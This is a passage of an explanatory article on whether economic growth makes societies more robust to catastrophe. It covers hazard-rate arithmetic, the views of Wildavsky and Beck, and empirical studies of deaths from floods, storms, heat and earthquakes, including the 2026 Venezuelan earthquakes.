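# Do societies become more robust to catastrophes as they grow richer and more capable?

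## What does it mean for a society to be robust to catastrophe?

A society is robust to catastrophe if it can take a severe shock, such as an earthquake, an epidemic, a failed harvest or a war, without losing a large share of its people or its ability to recover. Over the last two centuries most countries have grown much richer and gained tools such as sewers, vaccines and weather satellites. Social scientists have argued for decades about whether this has made them more robust. Some point out that death rates have fallen as incomes have risen, while others point to nuclear weapons, industrial poisons and other dangers that only rich and technically able societies could have made.

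Part of the disagreement comes from the word "safer", which can mean that a flood of a given size drowns fewer people than it used to, that fewer people die in floods overall, or that civilisation is less likely to end. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires a way to break a death toll into its parts and a way to measure the danger of something that may happen only once.

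### Events, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers split the harm from a shock into three factors. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a page on the United Nations' information site about disasters, gives the formula as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. For counting deaths it becomes:

deaths = hazard events × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard event is the shock itself, apart from any harm it does. Exposure is the number of people in its path, and vulnerability is the share of those people who die. For property, exposure is the value in the path, and vulnerability is the share of that value lost. An earthquake under an empty desert kills nobody, however strong it is, because exposure is zero.

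Take an invented country and its floods in two decades.

| | Earlier decade | Later decade |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 10 | 20 |
| People in the path of each flood | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of those people who die | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Deaths | 600 | 600 |

If a country has twice as many floods as it did in an earlier decade, and each flood reaches three times as many people, six times as many people are exposed in total. If the death toll stays the same, vulnerability, the chance that a person caught in a flood dies, has fallen sixfold. If the country's population has also tripled, deaths per inhabitant have fallen to a third. The same floods therefore support "no change", "three times safer" or "six times safer", depending on whether one measures total deaths, deaths per inhabitant or deaths per person exposed to each flood.

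Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, measured deaths as a share of the people exposed and found that the global average fell 6.5-fold between 1980–89 and 2007–16, while the share of exposed property lost fell nearly fivefold. The gap between countries is wider. According to global figures that Peduzzi (2009) cites, the least developed countries had 11 per cent of the people exposed to natural hazards and 53 per cent of the deaths, while the most developed had 15 per cent of the people exposed and 1.8 per cent of the deaths. By these figures, an exposed person in the least developed countries was about 40 times as likely to die as one in the most developed.

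That 40 is crude because it combines different hazards that strike different places, and Peduzzi recommends analysing each type separately. Events of the same type also vary in severity. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* points out that a flood can follow half an hour of rain or five days of it. An analyst who counts each as one event will record a fall in vulnerability whenever later floods happen to be milder.

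Wealth can affect hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and not always in the same direction. Richer people can afford stronger houses, which lowers vulnerability. But PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* lists economic development itself among the drivers of risk, because it puts more buildings, and more valuable ones, in dangerous places such as flood plains. Population growth also increases exposure, even without growth in wealth. UChicago News' *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths* reports that deadly floods and storms have become more frequent in Africa, apparently because more people live on land that floods. Industrial emissions affect the hazards themselves by changing the climate that produces them.

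### The hazard rate

Multiplying three factors works well for floods, which happen often enough to be counted. For a catastrophe that might happen once or never, it is more useful to estimate the hazard rate, which is the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened already.

A small hazard rate adds up. Suppose that some catastrophe has a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent, one chance in a thousand each year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999, and the chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 0.905. So the chance that the catastrophe strikes within the century is about 9.5 per cent. (It falls a little short of 10 because a later year poses a danger only if the earlier years have passed safely.) In general, for a constant hazard rate *h* over *n* years:

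chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent, compared with just under 1 per cent if the annual risk is 0.01 per cent.

Over very long periods, whether the annual rate is rising or falling matters more than its level today. If the rate stays at 0.1 per cent, the catastrophe is almost certain to happen eventually. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of the catastrophe ever happening is only about 18 per cent, because each century adds half as much risk as the one before.

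When several causes could bring about the same disaster and each has a small hazard rate, the total rate is roughly the sum of their rates. People who debate the timing of one technology therefore use "background hazard" to mean the hazard rate from all other causes.

Hydrologists can use past floods to estimate how often a large flood will occur on a given river. Human extinction has no past cases, so any estimate of its rate has to come from near misses, smaller events, models and judgement.

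### Three claims

With these tools it is possible to state what people might mean when they say that development makes societies robust:

1. The vulnerability claim: a given shock kills fewer people in a richer and more capable society.
2. The toll claim: the total number of deaths from catastrophes falls as societies develop.
3. The existential claim: the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe falls as capability grows. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

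The invented floods above show that the vulnerability claim can hold while the toll claim fails. The toll claim can also hold while the existential claim fails. Suppose a world uses vaccines, grain stores and sea walls to cut deaths from catastrophes from 3 million a year to 100,000, but the same advances in chemistry and biology let it build a weapon that has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing all of its 8 billion people. The weapon adds 8 million to the expected number of deaths a year, which rises from 3 million to 8.1 million. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the weapon kills no one in its first century, and in that case the records for that century would show only the fall in deaths.

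The real world is uncomfortably similar to this hypothetical one. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, called it irrefutable that plague, famine and widespread infant death had ended in technically advanced societies. He also allowed that pessimists could say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons, genetically engineered microbes and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both remarks can be correct, because the first is about tolls and the second is about hazard rates.

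The existential claim bears on the timing of advanced AI. One argument against slowing its development is that delay leaves the world exposed to every other danger for longer. At a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years would carry about a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk is smaller if the background hazard falls as ordinary growth continues, and larger if it rises.

### Wildavsky: richer is safer

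The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument that economic growth makes people safer. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) wrote that every increase in industrialisation and wealth between 1870 and 1970 brought more safety from accident and disease, "except possibly at the highest levels". A 1981 version of the essay added British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. He reasoned that if wealth protects people, regulations that reduce wealth to remove a small risk can cause more deaths than they prevent.

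Wildavsky turned this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), built on a contrast between two strategies. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means building the ability to cope with harms after they happen, including harms nobody predicted. He had already drawn the distinction in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

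He favours resilience because a government can reliably prevent a harm only if it knows what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would stop it without making things worse, and it seldom knows all three. The possible harms are endless, so guarding against each of them uses up the money and skill that people would need to deal with an unforeseen one. Prevention also tends to concentrate decisions in a few large organisations, whose mistakes then take effect everywhere at once. Many small trials, most of them harmless, teach people what goes wrong while the damage is still limited.

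*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of several books on risk, describes in detail what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a system as a whole stays stable only if its parts run risks and sometimes fail. For example, firms go bankrupt and the economy adapts. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can both predict the danger and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he preferred to rely mainly on resilience.

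In this theory, wealth protects a society even against dangers that no one has identified. In their encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that "a little richer is a lot safer". They cite Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from the factory. The estimate assumes that higher income causes longer life. But healthy men also find it easier to earn more, and to the extent that this explains the link, the estimate overstates the benefit of a pay rise.

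Wildavsky inferred from the long improvement in safety that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thought that at least some of the improvement came from anticipation, since governments watched for disease, traced its sources and acted on what they found. He also noted that backups protect a system only when they fail independently of the parts they back up. In large, tightly connected systems, one failure can cause the next.

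Wildavsky's argument has a deeper problem when applied to the existential claim. Societies can learn by trial and error only if someone survives the error, and the rule of sacrifice applies only if the whole outlives its parts. Neither condition holds in a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ends civilisation. This does not refute Wildavsky, who granted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm outright. But because his evidence comes from accidents and illnesses that societies survived, we can use it to study vulnerability and tolls but learn very little from it about extinction.

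### Beck: wealth that makes its own dangers

In the first chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that in advanced industrial countries, producing wealth systematically produces risks too. In his account, while people go hungry, politics is about who gets the wealth, and they accept pollution and accidents as side effects. Once hunger recedes, as he thought it had in Western welfare states, these side effects become a central political problem.

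Beck thought that older hazards, such as the stinking filth that killed people in medieval cities, came from too little sanitary technology, while modern ones come from too much industrial production. People cannot see or smell many modern hazards, such as radiation or traces of pesticide in milk, so they depend on experts to learn that they are in danger. The harm can also cross borders and generations, which makes ordinary insurance useless. One of Beck's examples is the nuclear power station, which private insurers would not cover.

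Beck summed up his view that modern hazards affect rich and poor alike in a slogan, "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He accepted that risks are still concentrated among the poor, and that people with money and education can avoid some of them by choosing where they live and what they eat. But he argued that this gets harder as the hazards spread, because rich and poor drink from the same water supply and breathe the same air. Sooner or later the harm also reaches those who caused it and profited from it, which he called the boomerang effect. His extreme example was nuclear war, which would destroy the aggressor too.

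Beck argued from cases such as dying forests, exhausted soils and poisons in mothers' milk. These cases establish that industry creates new hazards, but not that people in industrial countries die sooner. His argument didn't require that, because much of his concern was with damage still to come. Falling death rates, Wildavsky's main evidence, therefore do little to refute Beck. They disagree mainly over whether the capability that creates a danger also supplies the means to contain it soon enough. Some economists have proposed a compromise in which existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling as income grows.

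Beck's treatment of probability explains why the two men disagreed about the same century. For opponents of nuclear energy, he wrote, even a tiny chance of an accident is too large when one accident means annihilation. Taken literally, this argument would rule out every course of action, including staying poor, because each carries some tiny chance of disaster. The hazard rate lets us compare these risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of annihilation each year is a thousand times worse than a one-in-a-million chance.

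### What income per head measures

Nearly all the statistical evidence on these questions uses income per head, usually gross domestic product per head, to stand for development. This is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population and adjusted for prices so that countries and years can be compared. It is an average, so it does not show how many people are poor. It also covers only one year's production, so a country with a low income this year may still have the sea walls and hospitals it built in better times.

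Income is an imperfect guide to technical capability. A poor country today can use vaccines, mobile phones and satellite forecasts that even the richest country could not have bought in 1900, while a country can earn a very high income from oil and invent almost nothing. The difference between income and capability matters most for the existential claim, because what a civilisation can build or destroy depends on what it knows how to do.

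Income also does not measure a state's ability to collect taxes, enforce a building code, or persuade a coastal town to leave before a storm. PreventionWeb lists weak governance as a driver of disaster risk separately from poverty, and the Wildavskys count organisational capacity and knowledge alongside wealth among the resources that resilience requires. These things tend to grow together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Wildavskys' table of American death rates shows that typhoid killed about 27 people per 100,000 a year at the start of the twentieth century and 0.1 in 1950. Over those decades Americans became richer, their cities began to filter and chlorinate drinking water, and public health departments grew. A graph of typhoid deaths against income would show a strong correlation but would not reveal which of these changes reduced the deaths.

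Higher income sometimes even goes with shorter lives. Katzman observed that people in Utah lived much longer than people in Nevada, although Nevada was the richer state, and he attributed the difference largely to lifestyle.

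## Do storms, floods, heat and earthquakes kill fewer people in richer countries?

Storms and floods kill far fewer people in rich countries than in poor ones. Earthquakes mostly follow the same pattern, with some deadly exceptions. Records of heat deaths seem to show the opposite, but problems with those records cause much of the difficulty in comparing countries.

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had about as many natural disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths from them, so the number of disasters does not explain their lower death tolls. However, Kahn used national totals, which do not show how many people were in the path of each event. Measuring vulnerability requires estimating that number for thousands of separate disasters.

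### Storms and floods

Formetta and Feyen, whose study found a 6.5-fold fall in the death rate among exposed people, used a database from the reinsurance company Munich Re. It lists 16,412 floods, windstorms, heatwaves, cold spells and droughts between 1980 and 2016, with 815,293 deaths. The database gives a point on the map for each event but not the area affected, so they counted everyone within a circle around the point as exposed. For river and coastal floods, they counted only the people on land that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. Nobody knows the right size for the circle, so they tried radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 kilometres.

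A circle poorly matches the shape of a hurricane's track or a flooded valley, so the death rates calculated from it are unreliable as absolute numbers. But if the error is about as large in 2015 as in 1985, it mostly cancels out when comparing the two years. The death rate fell over time for every radius used.

In 2007–2016, an exposed person in a low or lower-middle income country was 4.4 times as likely to die as one in a richer country, down from roughly 11 times in the 1980s. The poorer group's death rate was nine times as high for coastal floods and wind, but only 1.5 times as high for general floods. Formetta and Feyen suggest that sea defences cost so much that countries may build them only after reaching a certain level of wealth. The 1.5 for general floods depends on where one draws the line between rich and poor. An earlier study that compared only the richest countries with the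 poorest found a 17-fold gap.

They also sorted the events by the country's income at the time and fitted a power law, a curve in which each doubling of income cuts the death rate by the same proportion. For example, if each doubling halved the death rate, a country that went from $1,000 to $2,000 a head would cut its rate from 100 to 50 per million people exposed, and one that went from $32,000 to $64,000 would cut it from about 3 to 1.5. Each doubling lowers the death rate by less in rich countries because the rate is already low. Individual events scatter widely around the curve, and for floods it does not fit the poorest countries well, where the death rate may rise with income before it falls.

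Formetta and Feyen summarised each year by its median death rate, the middle value when all the events are ranked. This keeps a single freak disaster from distorting the trend, but it also means that the worst events hardly count. If a cyclone kills 100,000 people instead of 1,000, the median stays the same. Their 6.5-fold fall therefore describes a typical disaster and doesn't show whether protection extends to the very largest ones. Better reporting could also exaggerate the fall. The number of recorded events grew by about 17 a year, and if many of the additions were minor floods that would have gone unrecorded in 1980, they would lower the median without making anyone safer.

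The same doubt applies to simpler averages. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (2021) reports that the average flood killed 493 people in 1960–1979 and 37 in 2000–2019, while deaths in the average storm fell from 2,585 to 108. But the earlier storm figure includes the 1970 cyclone in what is now Bangladesh, which killed at least 300,000 people, and the later figures for both floods and storms probably include many small events of a kind that used to go unrecorded.

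Cael (2025), in *Climate Hazard Mortality*, dealt with both problems by looking only at deadly events, nearly 2,000 of them since 1988, and by using a statistical model designed for erratic data. Most floods on such a list kill a few dozen people and a few kill tens of thousands, so one bad year can create a false trend or hide a real one. The first part of Cael's model estimates how many deadly events to expect in a year. The second estimates the odds that an event which has already passed a threshold will go on to kill 100 people, or 1,000, or 50,000, and treats the largest death tolls as rare but expected. Both parts can vary over time, so the model can distinguish changes in how often disasters happen from changes in how deadly they are.

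The clearest change was in Asia, where floods and storms became much less deadly. Cael estimated that falling vulnerability saved about 350,000 lives there, with a plausible range of 220,000 to 560,000. As Appell, in *A new look at trends in human deaths due to climate extremes*, explains, the comparison is with a world in which Asia's population grew as it did but people stayed as vulnerable as before. Asian floods and storms that killed 30 people or more caused 511,875 recorded deaths between 1988 and 2024. Without the improvement the toll would have been about 860,000, so the improvement cut it by about 40 per cent. Cael calls this conservative, since it makes no allowance for the heavier rain that climate change has brought. (Accounts differ on whether deadly events in Asia also became rarer. Cael's abstract says they did, and Appell says they did not.)

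This is probably the best evidence for the vulnerability claim, because it does not depend on circles drawn on a map or on how well anyone recorded small events. Fewer people died than population growth would suggest, but the cause is inferred. Cael attributes the difference to development, better infrastructure, early warnings and emergency response. We cannot tell from the data how much each of these contributed, or whether income itself had any effect.

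In Africa, by contrast, deadly floods and storms became more frequent. The continent also had the most extreme outlier in the data, Storm Daniel, which flooded eastern Libya in September 2023. Carbon Brief's *Africa's extreme weather has killed at least 15,000 people in 2023* (2023) attributes 11,300 deaths to the Libyan floods, out of at least 15,700 from extreme weather across Africa that year. Cael's model predicts an African flood or storm that deadly once in two centuries, but this is a long extrapolation from less than four decades of data. Libya's oil put it in the World Bank's upper-middle income class, so Formetta and Feyen would have placed it in their richer group, but it had also been through a decade of civil conflict.

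### The total number of deaths

Lower vulnerability has not produced an obvious fall in total deaths. In Formetta and Feyen's data, deaths from weather disasters rose by about 365 a year between 1980 and 2016, but the yearly totals varied so much that the rise could easily be chance. World population grew by about two-thirds over the same period, so with total deaths roughly flat, deaths per person fell.

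More recent totals come from EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium have run since 1988. AFP's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up* (2026) used it to count 305,156 deaths from weather disasters between 2015 and 2025, down from 354,428 in the previous decade. Flood deaths fell from 66,043 to 55,423. Storm deaths fell from 184,237 to 36,652, but most of that drop is due to a single storm, Cyclone Nargis, which killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. Without Nargis, storm deaths still fell from about 46,000 to 37,000, even though the later period was a year longer and the world had more people.

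EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) reports 16,607 deaths from 358 disasters in 2025, including earthquakes, compared with an average of 57,429 deaths a year over the previous two decades. That average includes several mega-disasters, and 2025 had none. Munich Re, which leaves out heatwaves and droughts, counted 17,200 deaths in 2025, close to its ten-year average of 17,800 but far below its thirty-year average of 41,900. Its chief climate scientist, Tobias Grimm, told AFP that there was "no clear trend" in deaths from natural disasters. Deaths vary so much from year to year that whether the trend looks falling or flat can depend on the starting year.

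Database rules also affect the totals. EM-DAT includes a disaster only if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. So if a sea wall prevents all harm, the storm may never enter the database, and average deaths per recorded disaster will understate the wall's benefit. Drought deaths are almost absent. Munich Re's database recorded no drought deaths in 37 years, yet EM-DAT's report includes an estimate of around 71,100 excess deaths in Somalia during 30 months of drought and famine between 2021 and 2024. Formetta and Feyen compared Munich Re's figures with EM-DAT's and found very similar death totals, which is reassuring about storms and floods but not about anything that both databases miss.

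### Heat

Heat is the largest thing that both miss. The heat deaths that AFP found in EM-DAT for 2022, 2023 and 2024 add up to about 176,600, more than half of all the weather deaths recorded for 2015–2025. The Lancet Countdown, a project that monitors climate and health, estimates a far higher toll of 546,000 heat deaths a year for 2012–2021.

Heat deaths are harder to identify than flood deaths because heat mostly kills people whose hearts, lungs or kidneys were already weak, and the death certificate usually names the illness. Statisticians instead compare daily deaths with daily temperatures over many years and estimate how many more people died than would have in milder weather. This is a form of excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without the crisis. The method requires good daily records of deaths, which Europe has and many poor countries lack.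 Researchers can use models to estimate heat deaths in places without records by assuming that people there respond to heat much as people do in similar places with records.

EM-DAT holds few modelled estimates of heat deaths outside Europe, so its count is heavily skewed towards Europe. It has almost 61,800 heat deaths worldwide for 2022. UNDRR's *GAR 2025 Hazards* (2025), a United Nations assessment, gives an estimate of 61,672 excess heat deaths for that summer, from a study of Europe alone. That leaves only about a hundred deaths for the rest of the world, including India and Pakistan. Inside Climate News' *New Report Shows How Human-Caused Warming Intensified the 10 Deadliest Climate Disasters* reports researchers' view that millions of heat deaths may go unrecorded, especially in poorer countries.

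In Formetta and Feyen's data, heatwaves appear deadlier in rich countries. The European heatwave of 2003, with 68,312 deaths, and the Russian one of 2010, with 56,000, may help to explain this. The data contain only 231 heatwaves.

Early death counts are also incomplete. In April 2025, EM-DAT's *A Hot and Stormy Year* (2025) put deaths from all natural hazards in 2024 at 16,753, but by the following January the database had 66,825 deaths for 2024 from heat alone. The total for 2025 will probably grow in the same way. *Estimated 16,500 climate change deaths during Europe summer* (Lawler, 2025) describes a rapid modelling study of European cities that attributed 16,500 heat deaths to climate change. Inside Climate News' *Human-Caused Warming Tripled the Death Toll of European Heat Waves This Summer* reports that this was 68 per cent of the heat deaths, which implies about 24,000 in all. That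 would exceed the number of deaths EM-DAT has so far recorded from all natural hazards worldwide in 2025.

Bad records do not fully explain Europe's heavy toll from heat, because modelled estimates show it too. UNDRR puts heat deaths at about 489,000 a year for 2000–2019, with 45 per cent of them in Asia and 36 per cent in Europe, which has about a tenth of the world's people. One reason is that rich countries have more old people, partly because wealth helps people live longer. Most of those who died from heat in Europe in the summer of 2025 were over 65. Climate matters too, since people and buildings in cool places are less prepared for hot days.

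In *Understanding and Addressing Temperature Impacts on Mortality*, Burke, Wilson and colleagues (2025) assembled records of nearly 500 million deaths from 115 countries and territories. They found that, in relative terms, younger people are generally more vulnerable to heat and older people more vulnerable to cold. Heat can still kill many old people, because their death rate is already much higher and a small percentage increase produces a lot of deaths. They also found that hot places lose fewer people on a given hot day but often more over the year, because they have so many hot days, and that in most places cold kills more people than heat.

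They found that within countries, better-off people are not uniformly less vulnerable to temperature. The link with income is much weaker than it is for storms. Their review of 52 studies of ways to protect people found that many of the measures in use lack good evidence, and that some of the most effective have little to do with climate. That may be why growth has protected people less from heat than from floods. A flood warning and a road out of town protect nearly everyone, while heat affects people individually, in their homes.

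Deaths from heat are also rising. The Lancet Countdown's estimate of 546,000 deaths a year is 63 per cent higher than in the 1990s. World population grew by about a third over the same period, so deaths per head rose by roughly a quarter, partly because the population aged. Cael found that temperature-related deaths in Europe have increased largely because heatwaves have become more common relative to cold extremes.

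### Earthquakes

Nobody can forecast an earthquake in time to evacuate a city. Survival depends mostly on buildings, which last for decades, so people in a country that became rich in the 2010s may still live in concrete buildings from the 1970s. This is one reason earthquake deaths have fallen less than storm deaths.

In *Corruption kills*, Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) estimated that earthquakes had killed 60,000 people a year over the previous decade, an average dominated by five disasters. They found that deaths per head of world population had not dropped much over a century, despite great advances in earthquake engineering. Those advances save lives mainly in countries with the money and the will to enforce them. In 2010, magnitude 7 earthquakes struck both Haiti and New Zealand. The one in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people by most accounts, while the one in New Zealand killed nobody.

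The death toll in Haiti is disputed. Reuters' *Factbox-Latin America's 10 deadliest earthquakes* (2026) gives 316,000. Ambraseys and Bilham called 300,000 an unsubstantiated guess and thought an investigative count of fewer than 85,000 was probably accurate. Even the lower figure is about 160 times the toll in Chile, where a magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed 523 people that year, according to AP's *After Venezuela earthquakes, here are some of the deadliest in Latin America* (2026). A magnitude 8.8 earthquake releases about 500 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.

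These comparisons somewhat overstate how much safer the richer countries are. Haiti's earthquake struck close to its crowded capital, while Chile's began offshore and New Zealand's struck farmland before dawn. In February 2011, less than six weeks after the article appeared, a smaller earthquake much closer to the centre of Christchurch killed 185 people, 115 of them in one office building whose design a royal commission later found to be deficient. Exposure therefore explains some of the difference between Haiti and New Zealand, but far from all of it.

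Ambraseys and Bilham argued that corruption, as well as poverty, contributes to earthquake deaths. A builder can leave out steel or dilute concrete, hide the defects with plaster and bribe an inspector not to look. Richer countries generally score better on an index of perceived corruption, so to separate corruption from poverty, they identified the countries that scored worse than their income per head would predict. About 83 per cent of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes since 1980 had occurred in those countries.

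The percentage depends heavily on where a few huge earthquakes happened to strike, because those earthquakes account for most of the deaths. The index dates only from 1995, so the researchers had to assume that earlier scores were similar. They acknowledged that the correlation could not cleanly separate the effects of poverty from those of corruption, and that their figures had no predictive value.

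The Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026 fit their argument well. Two earthquakes, of magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5, struck the north of the country 39 seconds apart. The official toll was 920 after two days and 6,509 by late August (Smith, 2026, *Death Toll from Venezuelan Earthquakes Reaches 6,509*). Before 2026, the country's deadliest earthquake in modern times had killed 240 people, in 1967. The toll may still be too low, because as of July the government would not publish the number of missing (MercoPress, 2026, *Venezuela quake toll rises to 4,490 as government defends withholding missing figure*).

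Schmitz, Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *CNN investigation uncovers construction flaws in public housing towers that collapsed*, investigated fifteen state-built towers that fell in one coastal town in Venezuela's June earthquakes. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (2026), builders in five housing complexes had bent the steel hoops that hold a column together at an angle that broke the building code, and three other complexes had deep corrosion. Crews working around the clock had put up the complexes in less than a year, often under contracts that the state had awarded without competition. Engineers judged that such faults could have made the towers more vulnerable, which falls short of proving that the faults caused the collapses. The towers were part of a programme from Hugo Chávez's presidency, when oil money was plentiful, so a lack of funds is not an obvious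 explanation. One development in the area had given people new homes after deadly floods more than a decade earlier, according to Arab News' *The construction failures and risky geography behind Venezuela's quake tragedy* (2026). By August, inspectors had classed 10,696 of the 59,109 buildings they had checked as high-risk, according to IANS's *Venezuela reports 6,438 deaths from June twin earthquakes* (2026).

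On 10 August, seven weeks after the Venezuelan earthquake, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck western Colombia. AP's *Magnitude 7.4 quake rocks western Colombia, killing at least 111 people* (2026) gave the first toll, and Teraz.sk (2026) reported 329 dead by 22 August. The Venezuelan earthquake was of similar size but killed about twenty times as many people. Better buildings may explain some of the difference, but nobody can say how much without knowing how hard the ground shook under each city.

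The two deadliest disasters of 2025 were earthquakes too. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake killed at least 3,820 people in Myanmar, and one of only 6.0 killed an estimated 2,200 in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Both countries are poor. But the earthquakes of February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Türkiye, an upper-middle income country with a modern building code, so a higher income does not guarantee safety.

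### Lives and property

Growth has done much more to protect lives than property. EM-DAT's figures for 2025 show that deaths and property losses are distributed differently.

| | Share of recorded deaths, 2025 | Share of recorded economic losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 72.8% | 31.6% |
| Africa | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| Americas | 8.2% | 65.2% |
| Oceania | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Europe | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Europe's share of deaths will rise once heat deaths are counted, and Africa's share of losses is tiny partly because poor people own little that anyone insures or puts a price on. Still, none of the ten deadliest disasters of 2025 struck a high-income country. Four of the ten costliest struck the United States, including the January fires in Los Angeles, which cost $53 billion, more than any other disaster that year, but killed far too few people to rank among the deadliest.

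Formetta and Feyen found that total losses from weather disasters, after inflation, rose by about $2.6 billion a year between 1980 and 2016, a clear trend, unlike the change in deaths. Losses fell as a share of the income produced in the path of each event, but poorer countries still lost almost four times as large a share as richer ones, and about ten times as large a share to wind. On their figures, wealth also protects property, but the amount of property has grown so much that total damage has still risen.

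Geiger, Frieler and Levermann (2016) reached a bleaker conclusion in *High-income does not protect against hurricane losses*. They related hurricane damage in the United States to wind speed, the number of people in the path and income per head. Damage rose more than in proportion to income, so hurricanes destroyed a larger share of Americans' income as they grew richer. Forecasts let families evacuate, but their houses stay in the storm's path, and richer families build bigger houses on the beach.

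The two results may be compatible. Formetta and Feyen compared countries at all income levels and found most of the gain among the poorest, where the difference is between a shack and a house with a proper roof. The hurricane study covered a single country that had made that step long before. But Formetta and Feyen's method may also make rich countries look safer than they are, as they acknowledge. They had no worldwide data on the value of buildings and machines, so they used yearly income instead. A steelworks can produce the same yearly income as a software company but has far more for a flood to ruin. As rich economies moved from factories into services, income in the path of storms grew faster than the value of what a storm can destroy, so the measured loss rate would have fallen even if buildings had become no stronger.

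## Is it wealth that saves lives, or something that comes with it?

Rich countries tend to have honest building inspectors, good schools, stable governments and people who believe official warnings. Any of these could explain why fewer of their people die in storms and floods. If so, a poor country might get much of the same protection without first becoming rich.

### Comparing countries, and comparing a country with itself

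Most of the evidence comes from comparing countries. Suppose a typical flood kills 10 people in a rich country and 40 in a poor one. Income may explain the gap, but so may steeper valleys, heavier rain or a long history of bad government, and a simple comparison attributes the whole gap to income.

Another approach is to follow each country over time. If a poor country's income doubles in twenty years and its floods kill as many people as before, income alone can't explain why floods kill fewer people in rich countries. Economists make this comparison for many countries at once using country fixed effects, which measure each country's income and deaths as departures from its own averages. This removes the effects of mountains, coastlines and anything else that stays the same, including factors nobody measured.

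Incomes differ far more between countries than within one country over two decades, so this method discards most of the variation in income. It can also miss slow effects, such as the protection from a sea wall that a country pays for in a good decade and needs thirty years later.

### Ferreira's floods

Ferreira (2011), in *Nature, Socioeconomics and Flood Mortality*, made both comparisons using 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008. She measured each flood's magnitude from its duration, its area and how rarely a flood that severe occurs, and laid flood maps over population maps to estimate how many people were in its path. With magnitude and the number of people in the flood's path held constant, any remaining effect of income works through vulnerability.

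When she pooled all the floods, the coefficient on the logarithm of income, which is the income elasticity of deaths, was −0.437. One per cent more income went with about 0.44 per cent fewer deaths, and a doubling of income went with about 26 per cent fewer, since 2 to the power −0.437 is about 0.74.

By this estimate, a one per cent rise in income cuts flood deaths by 0.44 per cent, or about a seventh of one life in a flood that would otherwise kill 31 people. Ferreira misread it as 44 per cent, or 13 lives. At that rate, a country growing by 3 per cent a year would eliminate more than 80 per cent of its flood deaths in a single year.

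With country fixed effects, even the 26 per cent disappears. The coefficient becomes +0.076, and the margin of error for a doubling of income runs from 8 per cent fewer deaths to 20 per cent more. Deaths still fell by 2.6 per cent a year for a flood of given size and exposure, or about 45 per cent over the period. Ferreira suggests this was because international aid had become faster, but better forecasts and cheaper phones could explain it equally well.

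Income also seemed to help prevent floods. Countries had fewer and smaller ones as they grew richer, perhaps because they could afford dams and levees. Combined, her coefficients imply that a doubling of income goes with about 14 per cent fewer floods, each about 3 per cent less deadly because it is smaller, and so roughly 17 per cent fewer deaths. But the estimate for the number of floods is barely significant at the 10 per cent level, and the one for their size still relies partly on comparing different countries rather than following the same country as it grew richer.

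Oddly, less corrupt countries had larger floods. Ferreira guesses that they are better at moving people out of the way and then letting the river spread. For example, after the Mississippi floods of 1993, more than 25,000 homes were moved off the flood plain.

A later version of the study, *Nature, socioeconomics and adaptation to natural disasters* (Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent, 2011), is a World Bank working paper on the same 2,194 floods. It found that higher income went with fewer deaths in developing countries and more deaths in developed ones. The earlier paper had found more deaths with higher income in developing countries, "perhaps because of better reporting". The journal version, *Does development reduce fatalities from natural disasters?* (Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent, 2013), covers 2,171 floods in 92 countries. It found no direct effect of income that held up under the stricter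 methods, and an indirect effect that reduced deaths only in lower-income countries. Because the estimate for developing countries changed sign between drafts, the data probably can't settle the question, though the journal version is the best guide to what the team concluded.

### A replication

Toya and Skidmore's *Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters* (2007), one of the most cited papers in this field, found that disasters of all types from 1960 to 2003 killed fewer people in countries with higher incomes, more schooling, more openness to trade and stronger financial sectors, and more people in countries with larger governments. The income elasticity of deaths was −0.15 for all countries together, so a doubling of income went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths.

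In *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters"* (2013), Mercer and Reed obtained the original data from Toya and Skidmore and reproduced their results exactly. They then updated the figures, extended the data to 2009 and tried other statistical models. Updating the figures alone made the effect of income too weak to distinguish from chance. In their most revealing check, they ran one model on 3,474 disasters in 69 countries, with and without two kinds of adjustment.

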